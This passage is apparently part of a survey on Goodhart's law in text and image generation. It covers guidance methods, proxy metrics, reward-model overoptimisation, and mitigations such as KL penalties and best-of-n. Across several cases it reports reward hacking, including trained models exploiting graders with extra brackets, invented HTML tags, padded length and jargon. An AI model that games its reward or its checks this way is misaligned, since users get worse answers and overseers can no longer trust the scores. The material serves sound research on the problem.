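Suppose a two-pixel picture has predicted clean values of (0.4, 0.2) with the prompt. The prompted prediction differs from the unprompted one by (0.15, 0.20), which divides into a parallel part of (0.20, 0.10) and an orthogonal part of (−0.05, 0.10). At w = 5, guidance adds four times the difference:

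- Adding both parts gives (1.0, 1.0), with both pixels at the maximum.
- Adding only the parallel part gives (1.2, 0.6), the original picture multiplied by three.
- Adding only the orthogonal part gives (0.2, 0.6), a different picture within the normal range.

Sadat and colleagues found that the parallel part mostly added saturation, while the orthogonal part improved quality. Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), reduces or removes the parallel part. It also caps the size of each change and partly cancels changes that repeat those of earlier steps. The table compares ordinary guidance with APG at the same w. Recall measures how much of the variety in real pictures also appears in the generated ones.

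| Generator | w | FID | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

Sadat and colleagues credit the lower saturation mainly to the treatment of the parallel part. But when they left out that treatment on EDM2-S and kept the rest of APG, saturation was 0.37, so the other two changes were enough to produce most of the improvement. Removing the cap worsened FID the most, raising it to 7.93.

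*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) confirms that the parallel part can be large. In its tests of autoguidance, a variant that pushes pictures away from a weaker model's predictions instead of from unprompted ones, the parallel part was 50–60% as large as the whole change. A correction based on the same idea raised the usable w from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3.

Developers relying on HPS v2 would have rejected APG. HPS v2 scored APG's pictures higher than those of ordinary guidance in only 18% of comparisons on the 3,200 prompts in *Guidance Matters*. *Guidance Matters* attributes this to the bias towards saturated colours, which the photograph test makes plausible. But these comparisons used automatic scores, so they can't rule out real faults in APG's pictures as well.

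### Why pictures become alike

According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), guidance reduces variety because it concentrates probability on the most typical pictures for a prompt. The malamute example works this way. But in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024), Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues doubt that this concentration fully explains why layouts become so similar.

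In one simple simulation, a prompt had two kinds of correct output. With guidance set to w = 6 at every step, one kind almost disappeared, even though the model's noise predictions were perfect. Turning guidance off in the early, noisy steps brought it back. During those steps, guidance pushes outputs away from the unprompted prediction, which can carry them past one kind of correct output before any detail has formed.

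*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives two effects of guidance from a simplified mathematical model. Suppose the average unprompted output is at 0, and the prompt has two kinds of output, centred at −3 and 3. At a guidance strength of w = 3, guidance pushes the centres out towards −9 and 9, which exaggerates the distinctive features of each kind. Guidance also favours outputs close to the one the generator would produce if it started from all zeros instead of random noise. This second effect has a limit, so some variety should survive even very strong guidance.

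A test on FLUX-Klein-9B, a recent open image generator, used prompts whose unguided pictures split almost evenly between two kinds, such as animals facing left and animals facing right. As the guidance strength w rose, more pictures were of the kind that the mathematical model predicted, but the other kind did not disappear. The test used a modified noise start because an all-zero start often produced badly distorted pictures.

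### Guiding only the middle steps

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore turned guidance off in the early steps, where it was harmful, and in the late steps, where it had little effect. On ImageNet, the best FID of a large model called EDM2-XXL improved from 1.81 to 1.40 when they guided only 6 of the 32 steps. On Stable Diffusion XL, they guided half of the steps at w = 16, settings they chose by eye. The pictures kept more variety and natural colour, and generation was over 20% faster because the program skipped many unprompted predictions.

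Limiting guidance to an interval may help less on other generators. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) reports a test on a flow model, a close relative of diffusion models, in which this method left one measure of variety at 0.53 and raised another only from 0.20 to 0.21. CADS, which weakens the prompt's influence early in generation, raised these measures to 0.83 and 0.63. But the CLIP score with CADS fell from 33.65 to 17.62, so much of the added variety probably came from pictures that didn't match the prompt.

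### Scores that rise without better pictures

CLIP score has faults of its own. Saharia and colleagues note that CLIP is bad at counting, so a picture of four dogs may score well for "three dogs". In *Guidance Matters*, CLIP score generally rose with stronger guidance on Stable Diffusion XL, up to w = 20, even though the pictures got worse.

Optimising CLIP score directly can also worsen other metrics. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a network that learns how much guidance to apply at each step. Adding a reward for CLIP score raised it from 0.295 to 0.306, but FID worsened from 18.01 to 28.37. Some of that change may reflect lost variety rather than worse individual pictures.

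FID can be optimised in the same way. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) presents a method that steers the numbers Inception extracts from generated pictures towards those of real ones. On a dataset of face photographs, the method lowered FID from about 20.13 to 12.91. It seemed to work best when applied only in the last denoising step, when a face's main features are already settled. The lower FID may therefore reflect small adjustments that change Inception's numbers but that people would hardly notice.

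### The best setting depends on the judge

Moderate guidance is a form of soft guidance, because it shifts the model's own prediction toward the prompt by a limited amount instead of searching for the picture that best matches the prompt. The right guidance strength, w, depends on what the pictures are for. Someone who needs one unmistakable malamute can reasonably use a higher w than someone who wants 20 different ones.

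The best guidance strength can differ even between two measures of the same kind. Under ordinary guidance, EDM2-XXL had its best FID at w = 1.2. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept the formula but replaced Inception with the newer network DINOv2, the best w was 1.7. With guidance only in the middle steps, the best values rose to 2.0 and 2.9 respectively, so the best strength also depends on when guidance is applied.

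## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the seven cases, a score rose while some quality that people wanted got worse. The table lists the main losses and what revealed them.

| Case | Proxy | Method | Quality lost | Revealed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal answers | Citations, jargon and length | Reinforcement learning | The answer itself | Known correct answers |
| Style targets | Reading grade, formality or likeness to an author | Prompts, best-of-n, altered token probabilities, reinforcement learning | Other features of style, some details | Formulas for the other features, close reading |
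| Summaries and translations | Overlap with a reference, or a learned metric | Reinforcement learning, selection among candidates | Readability and relevance of summaries | Human raters |
| Chat assistants | Predicted preference, users' ratings or length | Reinforcement learning | Brevity, candour, sometimes accuracy | Users, expert testers, factual tests |
| Checklists | Weighted share of criteria met | Reinforcement learning | Correctness, relevance, conciseness | Three other language models |
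| Image training | Predicted beauty or preference, detected objects | Reinforcement learning | Realism, variety | Inspection, GPT-4o's ratings, measures of difference |
| Prompt guidance | How clearly a picture suggests its prompt | Exaggerated noise predictions | Variety, natural colour | Comparison with real photographs |

Translation is a partial exception, since the human rankings show inflated scores but not worse translations.

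### Four mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is *crowding out*, where qualities compete for something limited. In the legal case, a long essay and an answer could not both fit into 256 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk's training log shows that the average response grew from 136 tokens near the start to about 250 in the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256.

Checklist training fits this mechanism less clearly. Answers nearly tripled in length, so new content did not have to displace old content. The longer answers took more time to read, which could explain their lower ratings for conciseness and relevance, but not their false claims.

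A generator can also *exploit errors in the scorer*. Checklist graders credited criteria that answers didn't meet, and ROUGE gave summaries credit for broken fragments. On the model's answers before training, the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, according to the majority of three judges. By the end of training, all three judges rejected 65%, by weight, of the credit it newly gave. The 10.3% and 65% figures have different bases, but they suggest that a grader's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its error rate on optimised ones.

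Image training only partly fits this pattern. A human-preference score is wrong if it ranks a deformed picture above a well-formed one, but an object detector that ignores deformities is working as intended. Its fault as a proxy is that it doesn't measure them.

The third mechanism is that pushing one feature also changes *correlated features*. Making text harder also made it more formal, and strengthening prompt guidance made colours more saturated. Tests based on real chats can miss such links, because people often ask for longer, more formal text but rarely for shorter, more formal text. Chang and colleagues point this out and therefore gave common and rare combinations equal weight.

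Chat assistants are harder to classify. Their overconfidence after a length penalty would be an error in the scorer if the reward model favoured confidence, but crowding out if the penalty simply made them drop hedging phrases.

*Loss of variety* is clearest in image training and prompt guidance. Training on an author's style might cause it too, but nobody measured the variety of those stories. Loss of variety is arguably a special case of crowding out, because a generator's probabilities must add up to 1, so making one kind of picture more likely makes others less likely.

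### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by why the statistical relationship between proxy and goal breaks down:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also chooses favourable errors. Selecting translations with COMET, for example, inflates COMET even when the translations really improve. Some of this is unavoidable with any inexact proxy.
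- *Extremal*: optimisation moves outputs into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A little prompt guidance made generated pictures more like real ones, but strong guidance led to pixel values that no real picture has.
- *Causal*: somebody changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Splitting sentences with full stops lowers the reading grade without making the ideas any easier.
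- *Adversarial*: another agent with its own goals breaks the relationship. The translation competition comes closest, since the organisers wanted to identify the best system and entrants also wanted to rank highly. This needs no bad faith. BABEL is a purer example, because Perelman and the students set out to fool the scoring program.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied this scheme to reward models. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate its choices. When they optimised a generator against a small model, the large model's score for the generator's output first rose and then fell.

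The regressional variant alone can't easily explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then:

expected gain in quality = gain in proxy × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

When quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in quality. Other variances can make that share small but never negative, so quality should keep rising. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in quality to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, though they allow that errors with a different distribution could also have caused it.

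The scheme is less helpful when one failure fits several variants. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of them, and the resulting answers could look exactly the same in both cases. The failure would be extremal if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data but stopped being better beyond some length. It would be causal if informative answers tend to be long, so that adding words without information achieves nothing.

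Reinforcement learning also blurs a distinction that Manheim and Garrabrant's four-variant scheme relies on. Their first two variants need only selection among existing possibilities, while the causal variant needs an intervention. Reinforcement learning selects among sampled outputs and then changes the generator that produces the next ones. Loss of variety fits none of the four variants well, since it can happen even if the proxy measures the quality of each picture perfectly.

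### The theorem on omitted attributes

In the worked example with three qualities, optimising two of them eventually lowered the total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more general result. They make these assumptions:

- A person values a number of attributes, and more of any attribute is always better.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute always uses more of them.
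- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
- The optimiser pushes the proxy as high as the resources allow.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or unacceptable, wherever the person sets the minimum acceptable level of utility.

Utility here means the person's overall satisfaction. Diminishing returns are the typical reason for the last assumption to hold. The theorem then says that for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof has four steps:

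1. Choose a minimum acceptable utility and consider all the affordable states that reach it. By the last assumption, one of these has the highest proxy score.
2. Starting from that state, reduce an omitted attribute slightly. The proxy stays the same and some resources become free.
3. Spend them on an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy score is now higher than in any acceptable state.
4. The new state must therefore be unacceptable, as must any other state that scores higher than every acceptable one. An optimiser that keeps raising the proxy will eventually reach such states and stay among them.

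The argument doesn't depend on which attributes the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation program, where utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the program starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. The best allocation is 5 of each, which gives 20. Maximising any two attributes alone gives about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a utility of 14.1.

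### How well the theorem fits the cases

The condition that an omitted attribute can fall far enough matters because, without it, even complete optimisation can still help. In the three-quality example, no quality could go below zero, so a writer who started at 0.5, 0.5 and 11 would go from a true quality of 4.73 to 4.90. Something similar may have happened with the small Janus-Pro, the weak image generator that improved under every reward.

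In stronger generators, qualities that the score did not measure also improved. Training the large Janus-Pro on a prompt-matching score raised its ratings for realism and aesthetics. In translation, training on some languages improved results in others. These generators could probably improve in several ways at once because they were not yet performing as well as they were able to.

The theorem allows for such improvements to be temporary. It describes what happens when optimisation runs to the end, and developers usually stop much sooner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small gains in the proxy raise utility if the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at that point and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. This helps explain why early optimisation often works.

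Other assumptions fail more seriously. The theorem assumes that more of an attribute is always better, but people don't want ever more legal jargon, and a target reading grade penalises going too far. It also assumes that the proxy depends on the attributes themselves, so it doesn't cover a grader that gives credit for missing content. The theorem is best understood as a theory of crowding out, which can include loss of variety if each kind of output counts as an attribute and the generator's total probability counts as the limited resource.

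### When stronger selection stops helping

Another group of results starts from a simpler assumption, that the proxy equals true quality plus some error. In this case, how stricter selection affects quality depends on whether the highest scores come mostly from exceptionally good outputs or from large errors.

Suppose true quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The proxy measures it exactly, except that for one output in 1,000, at random, a fault adds between 1,000 and 100,000 points. Best-of-n then gives these results:

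| n | Chance that the chosen output has the fault | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.05 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.43 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 6.83 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 5.00 |

The fault is too rare to matter with few candidates, but with 10,000, a faulty output almost always wins, and its true quality is only average. If the errors were never larger than half a point, the winner's true quality would keep approaching 10.

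Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, as with incomes, and *light-tailed* if they are very rare, as with heights. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes several combinations of quality and error distributions, assuming that error is independent of quality. When quality has an upper limit and errors are heavy-tailed, average quality rises as selection becomes stricter, then falls back to where it started. When both are heavy-tailed, the result depends on which tail is heavier, and if exceptionally good outputs are common enough compared with huge errors, stricter selection makes the proxy more reliable.

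Selection can apparently become counterproductive surprisingly early when quality is bounded and the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with quality, keeping less than about the top 49% of outputs risks this. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply when errors are light-tailed, because selection can then remain useful with much less accurate proxies.

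### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four outcomes by what happens as selection becomes stricter without limit:

| Outcome | Relationship between proxy and quality | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive among the selected outputs | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to nothing among the selected outputs | Still approaches its maximum |
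| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "weak" and "strong" differently, calling Goodhart's law weak if the correlation among the selected outputs is near zero and strong if it is negative. When heavy-tailed errors bring a bounded quality back to its average, the result is therefore strong by their 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one.

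If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the result is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that it stays benign when the two are related, as long as quality varies more than error does. They also construct an example in which large, heavy-tailed errors occur mainly on bad outputs. Average quality then falls to its minimum of zero, and it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. Making the selection threshold ten times higher divides average quality by 100 in one version and by 1,000 in a version with a lighter tail. In their example, making the tail lighter also strengthens the link between large errors and bad outputs, so the apparent contradiction with the earlier results is not a real one.

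This link mattered a great deal in the legal model. Its reward could never exceed 6, so its errors could not be heavy-tailed. Accuracy still collapsed, because the essays that received the most reward for length were the least likely to reach an answer.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined two reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, which would be reassuring if the errors were independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues note that independence seems not to hold in practice, which limits what measurements of tails can establish.

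No experiment selects without limit, so the cases can only resemble these outcomes. The legal model comes closest to strong Goodhart. The medical model trained with a weak checklist grader got worse after its peak but still finished better than it started. This could be an early stage of either weak or strong Goodhart.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that strong Goodhart is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, because better outcomes require narrow conditions. It also argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The cases support the second claim better than the first, since the best amount of optimisation varied with the grader, the generator and the measure of quality. The first claim is weaker because severe harm isn't likely just because success isn't guaranteed, and several generators improved throughout the range that researchers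 tested. A held-out judge can also find a turning point during training, as one did at step 200 in the medical tests.

### Text and images

Programs can check some properties of text exactly, such as its length or whether a yes-or-no answer is correct. They can check few properties of pictures this way, since even counting dogs requires a detector, which can make mistakes. Researchers therefore often use one learned model to look for damage caused by optimising another model's score, and both models may fail to detect the same flaw, such as a malformed hand.

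People usually notice damage faster in pictures than in text. Anyone can see that a human body has a bear's head, but finding a false claim in a fluent medical answer takes time and knowledge. Sahoo and Shenk argue that legal text is especially risky because lay readers take citations and Latin phrases as signs of expertise, and their reward has the same flaw. They contrast it with computer code, where a program that doesn't run is obviously wrong.

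There are exceptions in both media. Readers could easily see that the ROUGE-trained summaries ended in fragments. Loss of variety can't be seen in a single picture or story, so a user who asks for only one may never notice it.

The difference affects who can act as a held-out judge. Votes from ordinary users are a reasonable test of whether pictures look good and match their prompts. For legal or medical answers, those users could favour the same length and authoritative tone that the proxy rewarded, so a reliable check needs experts or questions with known answers.

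## Limiting how hard a feature is pushed

Developers who cannot find a better proxy can optimise the one they have less strongly. They can penalise the generator for drifting from the reference model, stop training early, or choose among fewer candidates. These methods do not fix the proxy's faults. The aim is to get the early gains and stop before the faults outweigh them.

### The KL-penalised objective

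Training with a KL penalty maximises:

objective = average proxy score − β × KL divergence

Here β is the weight of the penalty. The divergence is the average of log(new probability ÷ reference probability) over the trained generator's outputs, using natural logarithms. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing. This requires the proxy score minus β × log(new probability ÷ reference probability) to be equal for every output, which gives:

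new probability = reference probability × exp(proxy score ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The earlier calculations about leaving out "that" and about two pictures with slightly different scores are special cases of this formula.

Suppose a generator produces three kinds of output. Ordinary outputs score 1 on both the proxy and true quality, and good outputs score 2 on both. Exploiting outputs contain something the proxy wrongly rewards, so they score 5 on the proxy but 0 on true quality.

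| | No pressure | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs | 90.0% | 84.1% | 73.5% | 19.5% |
| Good outputs | 9.9% | 15.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% |
| Exploiting outputs | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 64.6% |
| Average proxy score | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.40 | 3.74 |
| Average true quality | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0.51 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 3.96 |

Exploiting outputs are so rare at first that good outputs account for most of the early change. But an exploiting output scores 3 points higher than a good one, so the formula multiplies its odds relative to the good one by e³, or about 20, at β = 1, and by e⁶, or about 403, at β = 0.5.

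True quality peaks at a β of about 1.05. Compared with no pressure, that setting raises quality by only 0.08, while β = 0.5 lowers it by 0.59. In this example, a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should err toward a larger β.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels.

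Two formulas fitted the rise and fall of the gold score, which is the gold model's score for the optimised generator's answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then:

- for best-of-n, gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The number a reflects how much the generator gains early on, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's faults offset that gain. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

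Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they could be optimised against further before the gold score fell. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The gold model can miss flaws that people also miss, or flaws that people would catch, so a curve based on its scores may not show all of the harm. Still, the same shape has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With checklist rewards in medicine, Yang and colleagues saw the held-out judge's score peak around step 240, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%.

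### Penalties compared with early stopping

*Early stopping* means ending training, or going back to a saved version, at the point where a held-out judge's score is highest. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect. It made the generator stop drifting sooner, but the gold score at a given amount of drift was the same whatever the penalty's weight.

They warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the generator, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat restrained.

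The penalty did less well in a newer test. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. They tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the model over-optimised at every one. Using a larger training judge helped more, because the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later.

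Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a penalty can improve results beyond early stopping alone. They stopped every run early and measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the preferences for training the reward model, preferred the trained model's answers to a set of reference answers.

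| Size of model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The comparison somewhat favours the last two columns, because Ackermann and colleagues tried several strengths of each method to find the best one. Still, a penalty and early stopping were clearly not equivalent here.

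Experiments on school mathematics suggest that a KL penalty helps when the proxy is easy to exploit and only slows learning when the proxy is accurate. When a program checked the answers exactly, the penalty lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and left the 1.5-billion-parameter model's almost unchanged. When a small language model checked the answers instead, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. Without the penalty, a model learned to exploit this checker with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

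*Gradient regularisation* did better than the KL penalty in all of these tests. It penalises how sharply the average proxy score changes when the generator's weights change slightly, rather than distance from the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues argue that faults in a proxy are often narrow peaks, which a small change in the output would miss. They acknowledge that the method would not protect against a broad, flat fault.

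They also studied replacing the reference model during training. In theory this only weakens the penalty. Two rounds at β = 2, with the reference model replaced in between, multiply the exponential factors and so lead to the same probabilities as one round at β = 1. But a small summarisation model trained with such replacements won 78.1% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 62.2% with a fixed reference model, and no fixed β closed the gap. Of the four models they tested, three improved with replacement and one got very slightly worse. The formula describes the result of training all the way to the optimum, but in practice the result evidently also depends on how training proceeds.

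### What the divergence fails to register

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change, regardless of the effect on quality. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that a generator can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided that the reference model already uses them. Suppose the reference model takes a shortcut in 10% of its answers. A generator that takes it every time, and is otherwise unchanged, has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3. With a weight of β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.09 points. In the paper's analysis, raising β enough to prevent the collapse made training stall.

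In an extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk recorded a large fall in the legal model's accuracy at a divergence below 0.01. One response is to penalise only suspicious outputs, as GARDO does with images.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) do something similar with text in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model turns each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. When these numbers are treated as coordinates, the generator's answers from before reinforcement learning form a cluster, and answers that exploit the reward model tend to lie far outside it. Miao and colleagues penalise an answer's distance from the cluster, relative to the cluster's spread, which leaves the generator freer to change individual words.

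They also track the share of answers that are outliers, meaning answers that fall where fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would be expected. A rise in this share is a signal to stop training, and measuring it requires no held-out judge during training. But the measurements come from the same reward model that training optimises, so a fault the reward model cannot represent may not show up as an outlier.

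### How much pressure best-of-n applies

Best-of-n has no β, but its divergence from the original generator follows from n. Rank all possible outputs by proxy score and call an output's position u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary output is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n outputs falls near position u with a probability n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as high. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected outputs gives:

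KL divergence = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

The divergence is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3, so the compute needed to generate candidates usually limits how hard a feature is pushed long before the divergence gets large.

The formula assumes that no two outputs have the same score, and ties make the divergence smaller. For example, if half of all outputs pass a yes-or-no check and the program picks at random among those that pass, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is.

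Divergence from the original model is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had to diverge much further, both to improve answers and to over-optimise them. The two methods were much more similar at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak in answer quality.

Gentler selection also gives worse results when the proxy is good. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) had a vision-language model choose from 16 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and compared its choice with a single picture from a version trained by reinforcement learning on an object detector's score. People judged the single picture correct more often, by 5.5 percentage points in one check and 6.5 in another.

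Most of this gap came from prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. The trained version solved 20 prompts that the original failed in all 128 attempts, but the original solved half of those when given 1,024 attempts. Bhatnagar's judges checked only whether pictures matched their prompts, so the comparison doesn't show which method harmed realism or variety more.

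### Softer selection

Best-of-n always picks the candidate with the highest score, which is the score most likely to be an overestimate. *Soft best-of-n* instead draws one of the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three candidates score 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and λ is 2, their chances are about 12%, 27% and 61%.

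Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a way to choose n or λ, which they call *hedging*:

1. Collect a sample of outputs and score each one with both the proxy and a better judge.
2. Convert the proxy scores to ranks between 0 and 1, so that the size of a lead no longer matters.
3. Use the sample to calculate how average true quality would change with n or λ.
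4. Pick the value at which a further increase would bring no gain.

For soft best-of-n, the best λ is the one at which rank and true quality are no longer correlated among the selected outputs. The same condition, with proxy scores in place of ranks, gives a best β of 1.05 in the worked example.

The search is easy if quality has only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, average quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as n grows. The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose outputs have a quality of 1 if their proxy scores are in the bottom half, or in the top 1% but not the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. Average quality is then 0.51 at n = 1, 0.10 at n = 10, 0.90 at n = 1,000 and almost zero at n = 100,000. The theorem does hold if quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls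 after it, which is probably the usual case.

The first test of hedging used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, which it ranked in reverse. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft selection with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n for n above about 50.

A second test used proxy reward models trained on a larger model's preferences, some of them with a quarter of the training labels wrong. Soft selection with a well-chosen λ kept true reward at its peak, whereas true reward fell under best-of-n with a large n. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the proxy.

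But ordinary best-of-n also reached its peak if n was chosen well, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing where to stop, which comes from the better judge in step 1. Khalaf and colleagues list the need for such a judge as a main limitation.

Selection can also be too soft. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a robot-control experiment in which a flawed simulator scored 75 candidate actions. Under one type of error, moderately soft selection raised the rate of safe task completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. Very soft selection lost most of the gain over using no scorer.

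### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

All of these methods assume that a generator that stays close to the reference model can't exploit the proxy much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al.) proves that this assumption fails if the reference model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed. A generator can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model.

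The construction makes a few extreme outputs slightly less rare by raising the probability of a score above a high threshold t to 10/t. The average score then rises by about 10 or more, because a fraction 10/t of outputs now score at least t. The table gives the divergence for a heavy tail, where the reference model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and for a light tail, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ.

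| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain in the proxy takes less KL divergence from the reference model as the threshold rises, so no β is large enough to prevent it. In the last row, the relative probabilities of all but one in a million outputs are unchanged. If the extreme scores come from errors rather than quality, the outputs are on average no better than the reference model's, and hardly worse, so "catastrophic" here means that optimisation fails to improve them.

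The theorem matters only if the proxy can reach enormous values. It doesn't apply to a checklist score, which can't exceed 1, or to any other capped reward. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in learned reward models by repeatedly changing tokens in a text to raise its reward. If 1% of answers had been the best text they found, the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. This is nothing like the table, where a small divergence is enough to raise the reward greatly, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

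The theorem proves that a bad solution exists, but training would still have to find it. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely let both the score and the divergence grow. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence, or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. Once a few extreme scores dominate the average, and divergence is limited, making those scores more extreme raises the average more than keeping the other answers good.

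Optimizing a proxy can fail even when its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit. Gao and colleagues' gold scores still fell, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on quality. They give an example in which quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, but adds normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 to the mediocre outputs in between. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet as selection gets stricter, the selected outputs' average quality approaches 1 instead of rising without limit, because the highest scores increasingly belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors.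 Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1 because the best of the mediocre outputs, with a quality close to 1, need the smallest errors to reach a very high score.

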